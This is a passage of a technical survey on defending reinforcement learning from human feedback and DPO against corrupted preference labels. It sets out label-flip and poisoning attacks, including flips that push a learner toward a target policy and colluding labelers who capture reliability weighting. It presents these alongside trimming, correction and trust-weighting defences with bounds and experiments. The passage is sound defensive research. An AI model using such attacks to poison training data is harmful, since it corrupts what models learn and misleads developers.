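In multi-step RLHF, people usually compare whole episodes, such as two complete conversations. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that compares each new episode with one fixed reference episode. The learner requests labels only if it cannot yet predict the new episode's reward. It then collects many labels for the same comparison and estimates the reward from the share of labels that favor the new episode.

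Their adversary wants the learner to adopt a target policy. It leaves the labels unchanged for episodes that this policy could produce, and generates labels for all other episodes as if their reward were zero, the lowest possible value. The target policy is then the best one under the labels, so an ordinary learner ends up following it. The attack works if the reference episode either could come from the target policy or has a true reward of zero. Otherwise, the false labels would contradict the reference episode's reward.

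Yang and colleagues raise the reward estimates by an amount that depends on how many labels the adversary can flip, so the learner keeps trying episodes that may look bad only because of an attack. For example, if the learner collects 1,000 labels for an episode and the adversary can flip at most 10, the share of wins changes by at most 0.01, and the reward estimate changes by at most about 0.01/κ, or 0.57 for κ = 1/57. If the adversary cannot flip any labels, the method is the same as the standard one.

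### Protecting the worst outcomes

Asking many people about the same episode is not always possible. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, allow only one label per episode and limit the total number of flips over the run instead of the number per episode. Because a policy with a good average reward can still do serious harm in a few cases, their learner maximises conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average reward over the worst share p of episodes (the worst 5% when p = 0.05).

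The learner weights labels in the same way as the method of Di and colleagues, and then chooses the policy with the highest plausible CVaR. When the transition probabilities are known, the regret bound is of order

(d/κ)·√(T/p) + dC/(κp).

As p shrinks, the clean term grows as 1/√p and the corruption term as 1/p. At p = 0.05, they are about 4.5 and 20 times as large as for the ordinary average (p = 1). With a million labels, the corruption term therefore equals the clean term at about 220 flips, compared with 1,000 for the ordinary average.

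The difference comes from how CVaR weights episodes. Episodes in the worst share p have a weight of up to 1/p and the rest have zero weight, so the average weight is 1. Ordinary estimation errors are spread over the whole run, so the proof can use both the average and the maximum weight, which leads to 1/√p. Errors from flipped labels may all fall on the worst episodes, where each can have a weight of 1/p. Ni and Lai prove only an upper bound, so a better method might reduce this effect.

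If the learner also has to estimate the transition probabilities, the bound gains a term of order (H/p)·S√(KT) for S states, K actions and H steps. This term grows as p shrinks, even without corruption. For example, suppose a treatment has a reward of 0 in the 2% of cases where it fails and 1 otherwise. The average reward over the worst 5% of cases is 0.6. If the failure rate is really 3%, that average is 0.4, although the ordinary average falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. The adversary in this model can flip labels but cannot alter transitions.

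In simulations with 6,000 episodes, 20 flips and p = 0.2, the weighted method had an average regret of about 2,600 to 2,700 under four kinds of attack. A version that allowed for the same number of flips but gave every label full weight averaged about 5,400 to 5,500. A third method, which ignored corruption, sometimes had lower regret than the weighted one because it explored less. But with 80 flips, in all ten trials its confidence intervals at some point failed to contain the true coefficients, while the weighted method's always contained them.

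## Corrupted preference datasets: reward models and direct preference optimization

A developer who trains on an existing dataset cannot request more labels where the old ones look doubtful, as a learner that collects labels while it runs can. An adversary may also have read the whole dataset before deciding what to falsify. The dataset consists of N comparisons, each with two episodes (or two answers to a prompt) and a preference label. The adversary alters up to εN comparisons, and the learner chooses a policy using the altered data. The error is again how much less clean reward the policy earns per episode than a target policy, usually the best one.

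With numerical rewards, the error has a floor proportional to ε, however large N is. The same floor applies to preference labels because they carry less information than numerical rewards. The bounds in this section omit a further term that falls like 1/√N.

### A reward model with a margin for error

Mandal and colleagues gave the first algorithms with guarantees for this problem. The guarantees hold even if the adversary alters the descriptions of the episodes as well as the labels. Their three-step method assumes a linear MDP with unknown reward coefficients θ.

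1. Estimate θ by trimmed maximum likelihood, which looks for the coefficients and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that together make the labels in the subset most probable. The algorithm alternates between dropping the εN labels that fit the current θ worst and refitting θ to the rest. Before this, it filters out comparisons with extreme features, because altered descriptions could mislead the fit.
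2. Form a confidence set of all coefficients that explain the data almost as well as the estimate does. The average log-likelihood may be lower by about 6εH√d, to allow for the altered comparisons.
3. Find the most pessimistic reward function in the set, the one under which even the best policy has the smallest advantage over a reference policy. Return a policy that is nearly optimal for that reward function. The reference policy is necessary because labels reveal only differences in reward.

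Trimming can discard honest labels and keep false ones. Suppose 1,000 people compare two answers whose rewards differ by 1, and 731 of them prefer the better one. These labels imply a difference of 1.00. If the learner drops the 10 labels that fit worst, all of them honest votes for the worse answer, the estimate rises to 1.04. If an adversary has switched 10 votes from the worse answer to the better one, the estimate is 1.05 without trimming and 1.09 with it, so trimming increases the error, though it remains small.

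### Coverage and the reinforcement learning oracle

To choose a policy for a given reward function, the learner also needs to know how actions lead to later states, and the adversary may have altered the data on these transitions too. Mandal and colleagues leave the choice of policy to an "oracle", an existing robust algorithm such as the offline method of Zhang and colleagues. The oracle takes a reward function and the data, and returns a policy and an estimate of its value. The number of oracle calls and the size of the final error depend on coverage.

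The strongest assumption is uniform coverage, meaning that the feature differences between the compared episodes vary by at least some amount ξ in every direction. The estimate of θ is then accurate enough without a confidence set, and one call to the oracle is sufficient. The error is of order

(H³ + √(Hd)) · ε^(1−o(1)) / ξ.

The exponent means that the factor grows almost linearly in ε. More precisely, the factor is ε·e^√(log(1/ε)). At ε = 1% it is about 0.086, slightly below √ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01% it is about 0.002, about a fifth of √ε = 0.01.

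A weaker assumption is that the data cover the target policy. The learner then has to search the confidence set, so it needs to know how the best achievable value changes with the reward coefficients. If the oracle returns only values, the learner has to estimate this by making small changes to the coefficients. If the oracle's values are off by f and the learner changes the coefficients by h, the estimated slope is off by about f/h. A larger h reduces this error but adds another error of order h, so the smallest total error is of order √f. Since f is itself of order √ε in this case, the policy's error grows like ε^(1/4), which is 0.32 at ε = 1%. The learner makes on the order of H^1.5·d⁵/ε³ oracle calls, or about 3 trillion for H = 10 steps, d = 10 features and ε = 1%.

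Mandal and colleagues avoid this with their own oracle, which also returns the average features of the policy it finds. These averages are the slope the learner needs, because a policy's value is its average features multiplied by the reward coefficients. The error falls to order √ε · νH²d^1.5/κ and the number of oracle calls to order 1/ε, where ν measures how well the data cover the target policy's average features. This result requires ν to be bounded, which is not directly comparable with the condition for the ε^(1/4) bound.

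### Several agents with separate preferences

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies n agents that act in the same environment, like self-driving cars on a road. Each comparison has n labels, one for each agent's preference. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The error is the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change.

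Under uniform coverage, the gap is of order n·ε^(1−o(1)). Nika and colleagues also study data that cover only an equilibrium and every single-agent departure from it. The departures are needed because the learner could not otherwise tell whether an agent would gain by leaving the equilibrium. With this narrower coverage, the gap is of order n√ε, which has the same growth in ε as for one agent.

The method for computing slopes in the single-agent case has no known counterpart for games. Nika and colleagues instead use the slope at a true equilibrium and approximate it from feature differences in the recorded episodes. This is accurate enough because the equilibrium's gap is close to the smallest possible gap for every reward function in the confidence set.

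Both algorithms need far too much computation to be practical. The one for uniform coverage estimates the gap for every combination of policies, and two agents with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps have about 10¹²⁰ combinations even if they never randomise. Finding a Nash equilibrium is also intractable in general, with or without corruption. Nika and colleagues therefore give a third algorithm for a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws all the agents' actions together and no agent gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator. The gap is still of order n√ε, and the running time is quasi-polynomial, so it grows somewhat faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

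### Where the square root comes from

The √ε in these bounds comes from the confidence set. An adversary who alters a fraction ε of the comparisons can change the average log-likelihood by order ε, so the set has to include all coefficients whose average log-likelihood is within that amount of the maximum. Near its maximum, the log-likelihood falls with the square of the error in the predicted reward differences, so the average squared error can be of order ε and its square root of order √ε.

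Uniform coverage allows a more direct argument. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) uses ordinary maximum likelihood, without trimming, against an adversary who alters only labels. At the best fit, the average gradient of the log-likelihood is zero. If feature differences have length at most 1, flipping a label changes that example's gradient by at most 1, so flipping a fraction ε of the labels changes the average by at most ε. The log-likelihood curves by at least κξ in every direction, so the estimate of θ moves by at most ε/(κξ).

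The factors in the denominator can make the bound large even when ε is small. With features of this size, ξ cannot exceed 1/d. For d = 10 and reward differences of up to 2, the bound is at least 0.095 at ε = 0.1% and 0.95 at ε = 1%, ignoring constants. Zhou and colleagues found that an earlier proof by Mandal and colleagues wrongly omitted the factor 1/κ. The July 2026 version of that paper has a factor of e^(2L), where L is the maximum length of an episode's feature vector. If L is √10, the largest value the paper's assumptions allow for 10 steps, this factor is about 560.

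Without uniform coverage, the square-root rate may overstate the harm. Suppose 1% of the comparisons concern medication, the better answer's reward is higher by 1 in each, and an adversary flips all of these labels. The learner infers a difference of −1 instead of 1. Its squared error is 4 on these comparisons and 0 elsewhere, which averages 0.04 and has a square root of 0.2. If 1% of the questions a policy receives concern medication and it always gives the worse answer to those, it loses only 0.01 per question on average. The actual loss is of order ε, but a proof that uses only the average squared error cannot rule out an error of 0.2 on every question. The known lower bound is also of order ε, and Zhou and colleagues leave open which of the two rates is correct.

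### Reward models compared with DPO

Much of the same analysis applies to DPO. Zhou and colleagues show that RLHF and DPO both reduce to logistic regression on feature differences when a policy's log-probabilities depend linearly on known features (up to normalisation). RLHF estimates the reward coefficients, and DPO estimates how far the policy's coefficients should move from those of the starting model. False labels cause an error of order √ε/κ in either estimate, averaged over the data.

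RLHF can form a confidence set around the estimate and choose a policy cautiously, so its bound depends on how well the data cover the target policy. DPO does not measure the uncertainty in its estimate, and its bound depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered policy it could learn. For example, if the data contain no answers in verse, DPO may still make verse more likely because verse shares features with answers that people preferred.

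A later variant, χPO, reduces this problem by penalizing large changes in probability more heavily. In DPO, an answer that becomes u times as likely as under the starting model has an implied reward of β·log u. In χPO, the implied reward is β(u + log u). Suppose β = 1 and the labels imply that one answer's reward is 5 higher than that of another answer whose probability stays the same. DPO makes the better answer 148 times as likely, while χPO makes it 4.5 times as likely. The guarantee for χPO requires good coverage of only the target policy.

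*SquareχPO* (2025) adds protection against false labels by replacing the logarithmic loss with a squared one, which is bounded. Under the logarithmic loss, a false label that contradicts a confident model can have a very large loss. The original analysis gave an error bound of order √ε. *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) reduced this to order ε for the same algorithm, which does not need ε as an input.

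This result assumes a weaker adversary that cannot choose which labels to alter. Each label has the same probability ε of being false, and the adversary chooses only the values of the false labels. In the medication example, about 1% of the labels on medication questions would then be false, instead of all of them. At worst, the share that favors the better answer falls from 0.731 to 0.724, and the inferred difference falls from 1 to 0.96. Because the adversary cannot concentrate the false labels on particular questions, the squared error is of order ε² throughout, and its square root is of order ε.

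The bound of Weng and colleagues also has a factor of e^(2R), where R is the highest possible reward. The factor is about 55 for R = 2 and 22,000 for R = 5. They prove a similar bound for a learner that collects new labels during training, even if the distribution of false labels depends on what happened earlier. It is an open question whether the logarithmic loss can achieve the same under this kind of corruption.

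The table compares how the errors grow with ε, without the factors for κ, coverage, features and steps.

| Source | What the adversary can do | Coverage | Growth | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues | Choose comparisons, alter labels and features | Uniform | ε^(1−o(1)) | 0.086 | 0.002 |
| Mandal and colleagues, values only | Same | Target policy | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
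| Mandal and colleagues, with slopes | Same | Target policy, bounded ν | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Choose comparisons, alter labels | Uniform | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Zhou and colleagues, RLHF | Same | Target policy | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Zhou and colleagues, DPO | Same | All policies | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Weng and colleagues | Alter labels that chance selects | Target policy | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

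### Labels with privacy noise

Preference labels can reveal private information. One way to protect it is to reverse each label with a known probability p before the learner sees it, so that no one can be sure from a single label what a person chose. The usual correction for these flips multiplies deviations from an even split by 1/(1 − 2p), which is 5 for p = 0.4.

Zhou and colleagues show that the effect of corruption depends on whether it occurs before or after noise is added to the labels. Suppose an adversary changes 1% of the labels from b to a. If it does so before the noise is added, the noise weakens the false labels as much as the unaltered ones. The observed share for a rises by 0.2 percentage points, which the correction for noise scales up to 1 point. If the adversary acts after the noise is added, the observed share rises by 1 point, which the correction scales up to 5 points.

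They found the same pattern with GPT2-large, a small language model, trained on 1,697 invented comparisons between risky and cautious financial advice. Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected version of DPO beat the starting model more often when corruption came before the noise, and this advantage grew as noise increased. They picked the false labels at random, so the test measures the effect of order but not how much a deliberate choice of labels could add.

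### Treating false labels as outliers

Another approach is to let the model explain away a few labels. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every label its own correction δ. Let g be the estimated reward of the option that the label prefers, minus that of the other option. The loss for this label is

−log σ(g + δ) + λ|δ|.

The last part is an ℓ1 penalty, which tends to leave most corrections at exactly zero. For a given g, the best correction is

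δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − g, 0).

With λ = 0.9, a label gets a correction only if the model rates the option marked as preferred more than 2.2 below the other option, whereas with λ = 0.5, every label that contradicts the model gets one.

The correction limits a label's influence on the reward estimate to at most λ. Without it, the influence is 1 − σ(g), which is 0.99 for a label that contradicts the model by 5. The correction takes one line of arithmetic per label, so it adds little computation to training.

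Bukharin and colleagues prove a bound for S unrelated states and K unrelated actions. If s labels are corrupt, the average squared error of the estimated reward differences is at most of order

(s + SK) / (κ²N),

where κ is the smallest slope once the corruption is included. With 40 state-action pairs, up to 40 false labels leave the error at the order it has on clean data. If the adversary instead alters a fixed fraction ε, s/N equals ε and the square root of the error again has a floor of order √ε.

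The theorem does not show that the method can identify false labels if their number grows more slowly than N, although they present it as a guarantee of this. Its penalty corresponds to λ = 1 in the loss above. At that value, any nonzero correction adds more to the penalty than it removes from the rest of the loss, so all corrections are zero and the method is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood. The theorem's bound on the error of the corrections still holds, because only s of the true corrections are nonzero and each has limited size.

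Sparse corrections can identify flips more reliably when honest people agree more. Suppose someone flips a random 1% of labels. If the better option's reward is higher by 3, honest people choose the worse option in 4.7% of comparisons, and only about 17% of the labels favoring it are flips. If the gap is 6, honest people almost never choose the worse option, and about 80% of such labels are flips. The model must also have the right ranking to begin with. In the medication example, where the adversary flipped every label on medication, about 73% of those labels favor the worse answer. The 27% that favor the better answer therefore look like outliers, and correcting them would reinforce the false ranking.

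Bukharin and colleagues flipped the preference labels of the clearest comparisons in experiments on simulated robots. They measured the learned policy's return as a share of the return from training on the true reward. These are the averages over ten runs for HalfCheetah, a running robot.

| Share of labels flipped | Ordinary reward model | With corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
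| 12.5% | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The corrections helped at the higher rates, but they did not prevent the collapse at 25%.

They also added the corrections to DPO and trained Llama-2 7B on two public datasets without flipping any labels. Claude 3 Sonnet judged the answers against those of the starting model on 800 prompts. With the corrections, the win rate rose from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points from sampling alone. The method corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Claude agreed with these labels less often than with the others. Some of them are probably mistakes, but honest differences of opinion would produce the same pattern. When the researchers also flipped random labels, DPO with corrections still did better than ordinary DPO.

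### Removing the most influential comparisons

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, remove the comparisons where a flipped label could do the most damage, without trying to detect which labels were flipped. Their method relies on a property of DPO when log-probabilities are linear in the features.

1. For each comparison, let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the other one. Let b be the logarithm of how many times as likely the preferred answer is under the starting model. DPO computes z = β(θ·v − b), and the gradient of its loss is β(σ(z) − 1)v.
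2. A flip swaps the two answers, which reverses the signs of v, b and z. The gradient becomes βσ(z)v.
3. The difference between the two gradients is βv. It does not contain θ, so it stays the same throughout training.

The greatest effect of a flip is therefore β times the length of v, which is known before training starts. The adversary cannot hide this value, because a flip changes only the direction of v. If the adversary can flip at most m labels, the method ranks all comparisons by this value, removes the top m and runs DPO on the rest.

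Yang and colleagues compare the resulting gradient with that of DPO on the full clean dataset and split the difference into two parts. The defence bias comes from removing comparisons that may have been honest. The surviving attack comes from flips among those that remain. If s* is the highest remaining score, then

defence bias ≤ (m·s* + sum of the m removed scores) / N,

surviving attack ≤ m·s* / (N − m).

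Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons have a score of 1, the rest have 0.1, and m = 1,000. Flips can shift the average gradient of ordinary DPO by up to 0.01. After trimming, they can shift it by only about 0.001, but the bound on the defence bias is 0.011, so the total is 0.012. With these formulas, the total is always higher than the bound for ordinary DPO, because the bound on the bias already includes the sum of the m highest scores divided by N. Trimming improves on ordinary DPO only if the actual bias is well below its bound, as it is when the removed comparisons have nearly the same average gradient as the whole dataset.

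If training stays within a bounded region, dividing the total by the curvature of the loss gives a limit on how far the policy's coefficients can move from those of clean DPO, however long training lasts. Because the curvature can be very small, Yang and colleagues also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty increases the curvature but introduces its own bias. Another version gives the top m comparisons low weights instead of removing them.

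In the main experiment, they flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, so m was 48,000. They compared the clean DPO policy with the policy trained on the altered data using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical.

| Attack | Baseline | Low weights | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips of the most influential comparisons | 0.155 (ordinary DPO) | 0.064 | 0.018 |
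| Flips that push towards a target policy | 0.1296 (DPO with penalty) | 0.1232 | 0.1176 |

All methods in the second row include the penalty. The first attack flips only comparisons that trimming removes, so the remaining 0.018 comes from training on 112,000 comparisons instead of 160,000. The second attack selects flips by direction as well as size, so trimming misses many of them and lowers the divergence by only 9%.

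Yang and colleagues call the 30% rate a severe stress test. When 20% to 30% of the labels were false, both versions with the penalty stayed closer to clean DPO than ordinary DPO did, on this and two other datasets. With fewer flips, removing data and adding the penalty could do more harm than the attack. The highest-scoring comparisons are those whose two answers differ most, so filtering an uncorrupted dataset can remove some of its most informative labels.

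The guarantee requires m to be at least the true number of flips, but setting m too high discards more uncorrupted data than necessary. The guarantee also covers only policies with linear log-probabilities. In a neural network, the effect of a flip on the gradient changes as the network learns, so a score computed before training may no longer identify the most influential comparisons. Yang and colleagues have so far tested the method only on small neural networks.

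## When a share of the labelers is malicious

The defences for fixed datasets treat every comparison separately and ignore who supplied the label. Developers usually have this information and can use it to detect labelers who lie often, by checking how much they agree with others. Suppose honest labelers pick the better option 80% of the time. Two of them then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), while someone who always picks the worse option agrees with an honest labeler on only 20%. A hundred shared pairs are enough to tell these rates apart, but this check does not work when the flipped labels are scattered across many labelers.

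However, a single labeler may supply many labels. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of film-review labels from 203 people, who supplied an average of 137 labels each, with a standard deviation of 346. Someone two standard deviations above the average would supply about 830 labels, or 3% of the total from 0.5% of the people. Honest labelers also disagree, on 32% of pairs in the example above, so an honest labeler with unusual taste can look malicious.

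### How many liars a majority vote can absorb

Suppose 11 labelers judge each pair. Eight are honest and make independent errors, while three know the better option and always vote against it. The majority is right if at least six of the eight honest labelers are right, which has probability

28 × 0.8⁶ × 0.2² + 8 × 0.8⁷ × 0.2 + 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.797.

If all 11 labelers were honest, the majority would be right 98.8% of the time. If three of them are malicious, the error rate rises from 1.2% to 20.3%, so the majority vote is no better than the judgment of one honest labeler.

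| Liars among 11 | Average lead of the better option, in votes | Majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 | 98.8% |
| 1 | 5.0 | 96.7% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 91.4% |
| 3 | 1.8 | 79.7% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 57.7% |
| 5 | −1.4 | 26.2% |

An honest labeler who is right with probability 0.8 adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 votes to the better option's lead on average, and a liar subtracts one. If honest labelers are right with probability p, the average lead falls to zero when the share of liars reaches 1 − 1/(2p). This share is 37.5% for p = 0.8 but only about 17% for p = 0.6, so fewer liars are needed to erase the lead when honest labelers find the question hard.

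Adding labelers makes the majority vote more accurate only if the malicious share is below this threshold. With 101 labelers, the majority is right about 99% of the time if 27 lie, but only about 30% of the time if 40 lie.

A reward model trained on the individual labels also underestimates the reward difference between the options. With three liars among 11 labelers, about 58% of labels favor the better option. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.33, compared with 1.39 for the honest labels alone.

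Combining labels before training has advantages even when every labeler is honest. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) study ranking three or more items from comparisons. They prove that no convex loss fitted to individual labels can guarantee the correct order, even with unlimited data, whereas a squared loss fitted to combined labels can. Their theorems assume that the labels for each item are independent and come from the same distribution, so they do not cover malicious labelers.

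### Estimating each labeler's reliability

A majority vote gives every labeler the same weight. The usual alternative is Dawid and Skene's 1979 model, which estimates how often each labeler gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. The procedure below assumes two equally common answers and a single accuracy p for each labeler.

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for every pair.
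2. Estimate each labeler's accuracy p from how often they agree with the provisional answers.
3. Recompute the answers, giving each vote the weight log(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The weight is 1.39 for a labeler who is right 80% of the time, zero for one who guesses, and −1.39 for one who is right 20% of the time. A negative weight counts the vote in reverse.

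Suppose the three liars don't know the better option for certain and reverse their own judgment, so each is right 20% of the time. The majority is then right on 87.3% of pairs. Honest labelers agree with the majority on 78% of pairs and liars on 31%, so the liars' votes already count in reverse after one round. With enough pairs, the estimated accuracies approach 80% and 20%, and the weighted vote is right 98.8% of the time, the same as if everyone were honest, compared with 96.7% if the liars were discarded.

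Item response models, which come from educational testing, also account for each question's difficulty. In the simplest one, a labeler answers correctly with probability σ(ability − difficulty). A labeler with ability 2 is right 88% of the time on a question of difficulty 0 and 50% of the time on one of difficulty 2. Richer versions add parameters for how sharply a question separates able from less able labelers and for the minimum success rate from guessing.

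Wullschleger and colleagues fitted these models without knowing any correct answers. In November 2026 they reported a test on Dopanim, a set of photographs of look-alike animals that 20 people had sorted into 15 classes, with about five labels per image. They replaced all the labels from up to half of these people with random ones. A few such labelers barely harmed any method. As their number grew, both kinds of reliability model outperformed majority voting by a wider margin. The Dawid–Skene model generally did better when few labelers were corrupted, and the item response models did better when many were.

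Random labels are a mild attack, though. With 15 classes, two random labels agree only one time in 15, so random labels seldom outvote the correct answer. Malicious labelers who all chose the same wrong animal would be far more dangerous.

### Why collusion defeats these estimates

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that, given the correct answer, labelers make their errors independently, so it treats agreement between labelers as evidence of accuracy. The 2024 survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* singles out colluding labelers as particularly harmful to methods that assume this independence.

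Suppose three of the 11 labelers vote according to the same secret coin toss on each pair. The true explanation of the labels is that eight people are right 80% of the time and three guess. A false explanation is that the coin gives the correct answers, the three colluders never make a mistake, and the eight honest labelers guess. The false explanation fits better, with an average log-likelihood per pair of −6.24 compared with −6.70, because under the true one the colluders' constant agreement is a coincidence.

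Starting from the majority vote can avoid this trap. With three colluders, the majority vote matches each honest labeler on 78% of pairs and each colluder on only 60%, so the honest labelers get more weight. With five colluders, it matches each honest labeler on 63% of pairs and each colluder on 87%. The colluders' combined weight is then about 9.5, against 3.2 for the six honest labelers, so the coin determines the label for every pair. Weighting labelers by estimated reliability therefore reduces accuracy to 50%, compared with 63% for a plain majority vote.

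Colluders can also be honest most of the time. Suppose three labelers lie only about medication, which makes up 5% of pairs, and judge the rest like everyone else. Their overall accuracy is 76% instead of 80%, so their weight falls only from 1.39 to 1.15. On medication, the weighted vote is right 79.7% of the time, the same as the unweighted vote.

Some methods look for collusion directly. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) use how often each pair of labelers agrees. Among honest labelers with independent errors, these agreement rates follow a restricted mathematical pattern. Their method splits the labelers into two groups by finding those who fit this pattern. When there are two possible answers, it needs at least five honest labelers, and the adversaries must act without seeing the honest labels. To tell which group is honest, it also needs one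 trusted labeler or an honest majority.

### A guarantee when most raters may be unreliable

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, proved that a manager can find good items even if most raters are unreliable and collude. There are as many items as raters, and each item has a quality between 0 and 1. Reliable raters make independent errors. The others can submit any ratings and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The manager rates a few items chosen at random and wants to find the best fraction β of all the items.

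Let ε be the share of unreliable raters and τ the acceptable loss in average quality compared with the best selection. With 99% probability, the method succeeds if each rater judges on the order of

1/(β(1 − ε)³τ⁴)

items and the manager judges about 1/(βτ²), up to a logarithmic factor. Neither number grows with the size of the crowd. For β = 0.5, τ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, this comes to about 2,400 ratings per rater and 130 for the manager, without constants. If ε rises to 0.6, raters need about 20,000 each and the manager about 160.

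The method groups raters by opinion. Reliable raters roughly agree on the ranking, so they form one cluster containing a share 1 − ε of the crowd. If this share is 40%, the crowd can contain at most two separate clusters of that size, and the manager can use their own ratings to tell which is better.

In a large crowd, however, two raters rarely judge the same item, so they can't be compared directly. Steinhardt and colleagues instead fill in a table that marks which items each rater would place in the top share β. Reliable raters should have nearly identical rows, so the algorithm looks for a table that fits the observed ratings and has few independent patterns. It also limits how many items each row can mark. Without this limit, a spammer who gave top ratings to half of all items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.

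The manager's ratings are essential if most raters are unreliable, because the adversaries could copy the reliable raters' behavior with the items' names shuffled. By the two-world argument, no one could then tell from the crowd's ratings alone which group was reliable.

Reliable raters may be harsher or more lenient than the manager, but they must see a clear difference in quality wherever the manager does. The guarantee weakens as their ratings reflect those differences less strongly. If the manager's ratings are 0 or 1 and each reliable rating matches the manager's with probability 3/5, the possible loss is six times τ.

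### Learning to reverse a labeler's preferences

For preference learning, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give every labeler j a trust value wⱼ between −1 and 1, and assume that

P(labeler j prefers a to b) = σ(wⱼ · (r(a) − r(b))).

The learner fits the trust values and the reward model together. It largely ignores a labeler whose trust value is near zero and reverses the labels of one whose value is negative. Because all the data share one reward model, the labelers do not have to judge the same pairs.

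Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the label probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity, apart from a constant added to all rewards. Their proof requires the comparisons to overlap enough to link all the episodes and all the labelers with nonzero trust. The sign ambiguity matters because a policy trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the worst outcomes.

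The method chooses the sign by starting with equal trust in every labeler and a reward of zero for every episode. The first update then works like a majority vote, and later updates reinforce its direction. In 200 simulated runs with three reliable labelers and one adversary, the method always found the right sign. With one reliable labeler and three adversaries, it never did. With large random starting rewards, the success rate was 36% in the first case and 62.5% in the second.

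They also tried all 66 mixtures of reliable, random and adversarial labelers in a group of ten. The method found the right sign about 99% of the time when reliable labelers outnumbered adversaries, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. The threshold was at equal numbers because the simulated adversaries were exactly as noisy as the reliable labelers. Adversaries who lied more consistently than reliable labelers told the truth could win even when outnumbered, as in the vote of 11.

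An adversary who only sometimes lied received a trust value near or slightly above zero, so the learner lost the information in the adversary's labels. In simulated robot tasks with three reliable labelers and one adversary, the method still learned good policies where an otherwise identical learner that gave every labeler equal trust failed. Hosseini and colleagues do not bound the error of the learned policy.

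### Regret with several imperfect sources

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a bound for a learner that collects labels as it acts. In each of T episodes, M sources, which can be people, reward models or simple rules, compare the learner's episode with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal labeler would prefer the learner's episode with some probability, and each source's probability may differ from that. Over the whole run, these differences may add up to at most ω for each source. For example, a source that is off by 0.01 in each of a million episodes has differences that add up to 10,000.

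Shi and colleagues measure regret as the rate at which the ideal labeler would prefer the best policy's episodes to the reference, minus the rate at which it would prefer the learner's episodes to the reference. Their March 2026 algorithm has four steps per episode.

1. Fit a reward model to all M labels from each past episode, with a form of uncertainty weighting.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities, also with weights.
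3. Choose the policy with the highest plausible chance of beating the reference.
4. Keep a random selection of the past data that favors the most influential observations, so that a few of them cannot make the estimates unstable.

If the transition probabilities are known and rewards depend linearly on d features, the regret is of order d√(T/M) + dω. The table leaves out the factor d and uses a million episodes.

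| Mismatch ω | 1 source | 100 sources |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,050 | 150 |
| 10,000 | 11,000 | 10,100 |

Extra sources help while ω is below about √(T/M), because averaging reduces random error. Above that, the mismatch dominates and extra sources help little. If the learner must also estimate the transitions, the bound gains a term of order √T, at least 1,000 here. Extra sources do not reduce this term, since they all judge the same episode.

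No algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(T/M) and ω, up to logarithmic and problem-size factors. For the ω part, Shi and colleagues use two actions. In one world, the ideal labeler prefers action 1 to the reference with probability ½ + ω/T and action 2 with probability ½, and in the other world the actions swap roles. All sources answer by tossing fair coins in both worlds, which requires a mismatch of at most ω. By the two-world argument, the learner's regret is at least ω/2 in one of them, however many sources it has.

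Ignoring the mismatch can lead to much higher regret. On some problems, an optimistic learner that pools all labels and treats them as unbiased has regret of order ω√T, or 50,000 for ω = 50. The weighted method needs an upper limit on ω as an input, and choosing it involves the same trade-off as when C is unknown. A limit of √(T/M) adds little regret.

The result is more useful when sources are slightly wrong than when some of them lie. A labeler who reverses an 80% preference in every episode is off by 0.6 each time, which adds up to a mismatch of 600,000 over a million episodes. Since ω must be at least as large as the worst source's total mismatch, one such labeler makes the bound useless even if all the other sources are perfect. The algorithm weights episodes rather than sources, so it does not use a labeler's past lies to discount that labeler's other labels. Averaging also helps only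 when labels are independent, so 100 sources that copy one another provide no more information than one.

### Labelers who lie to get their way

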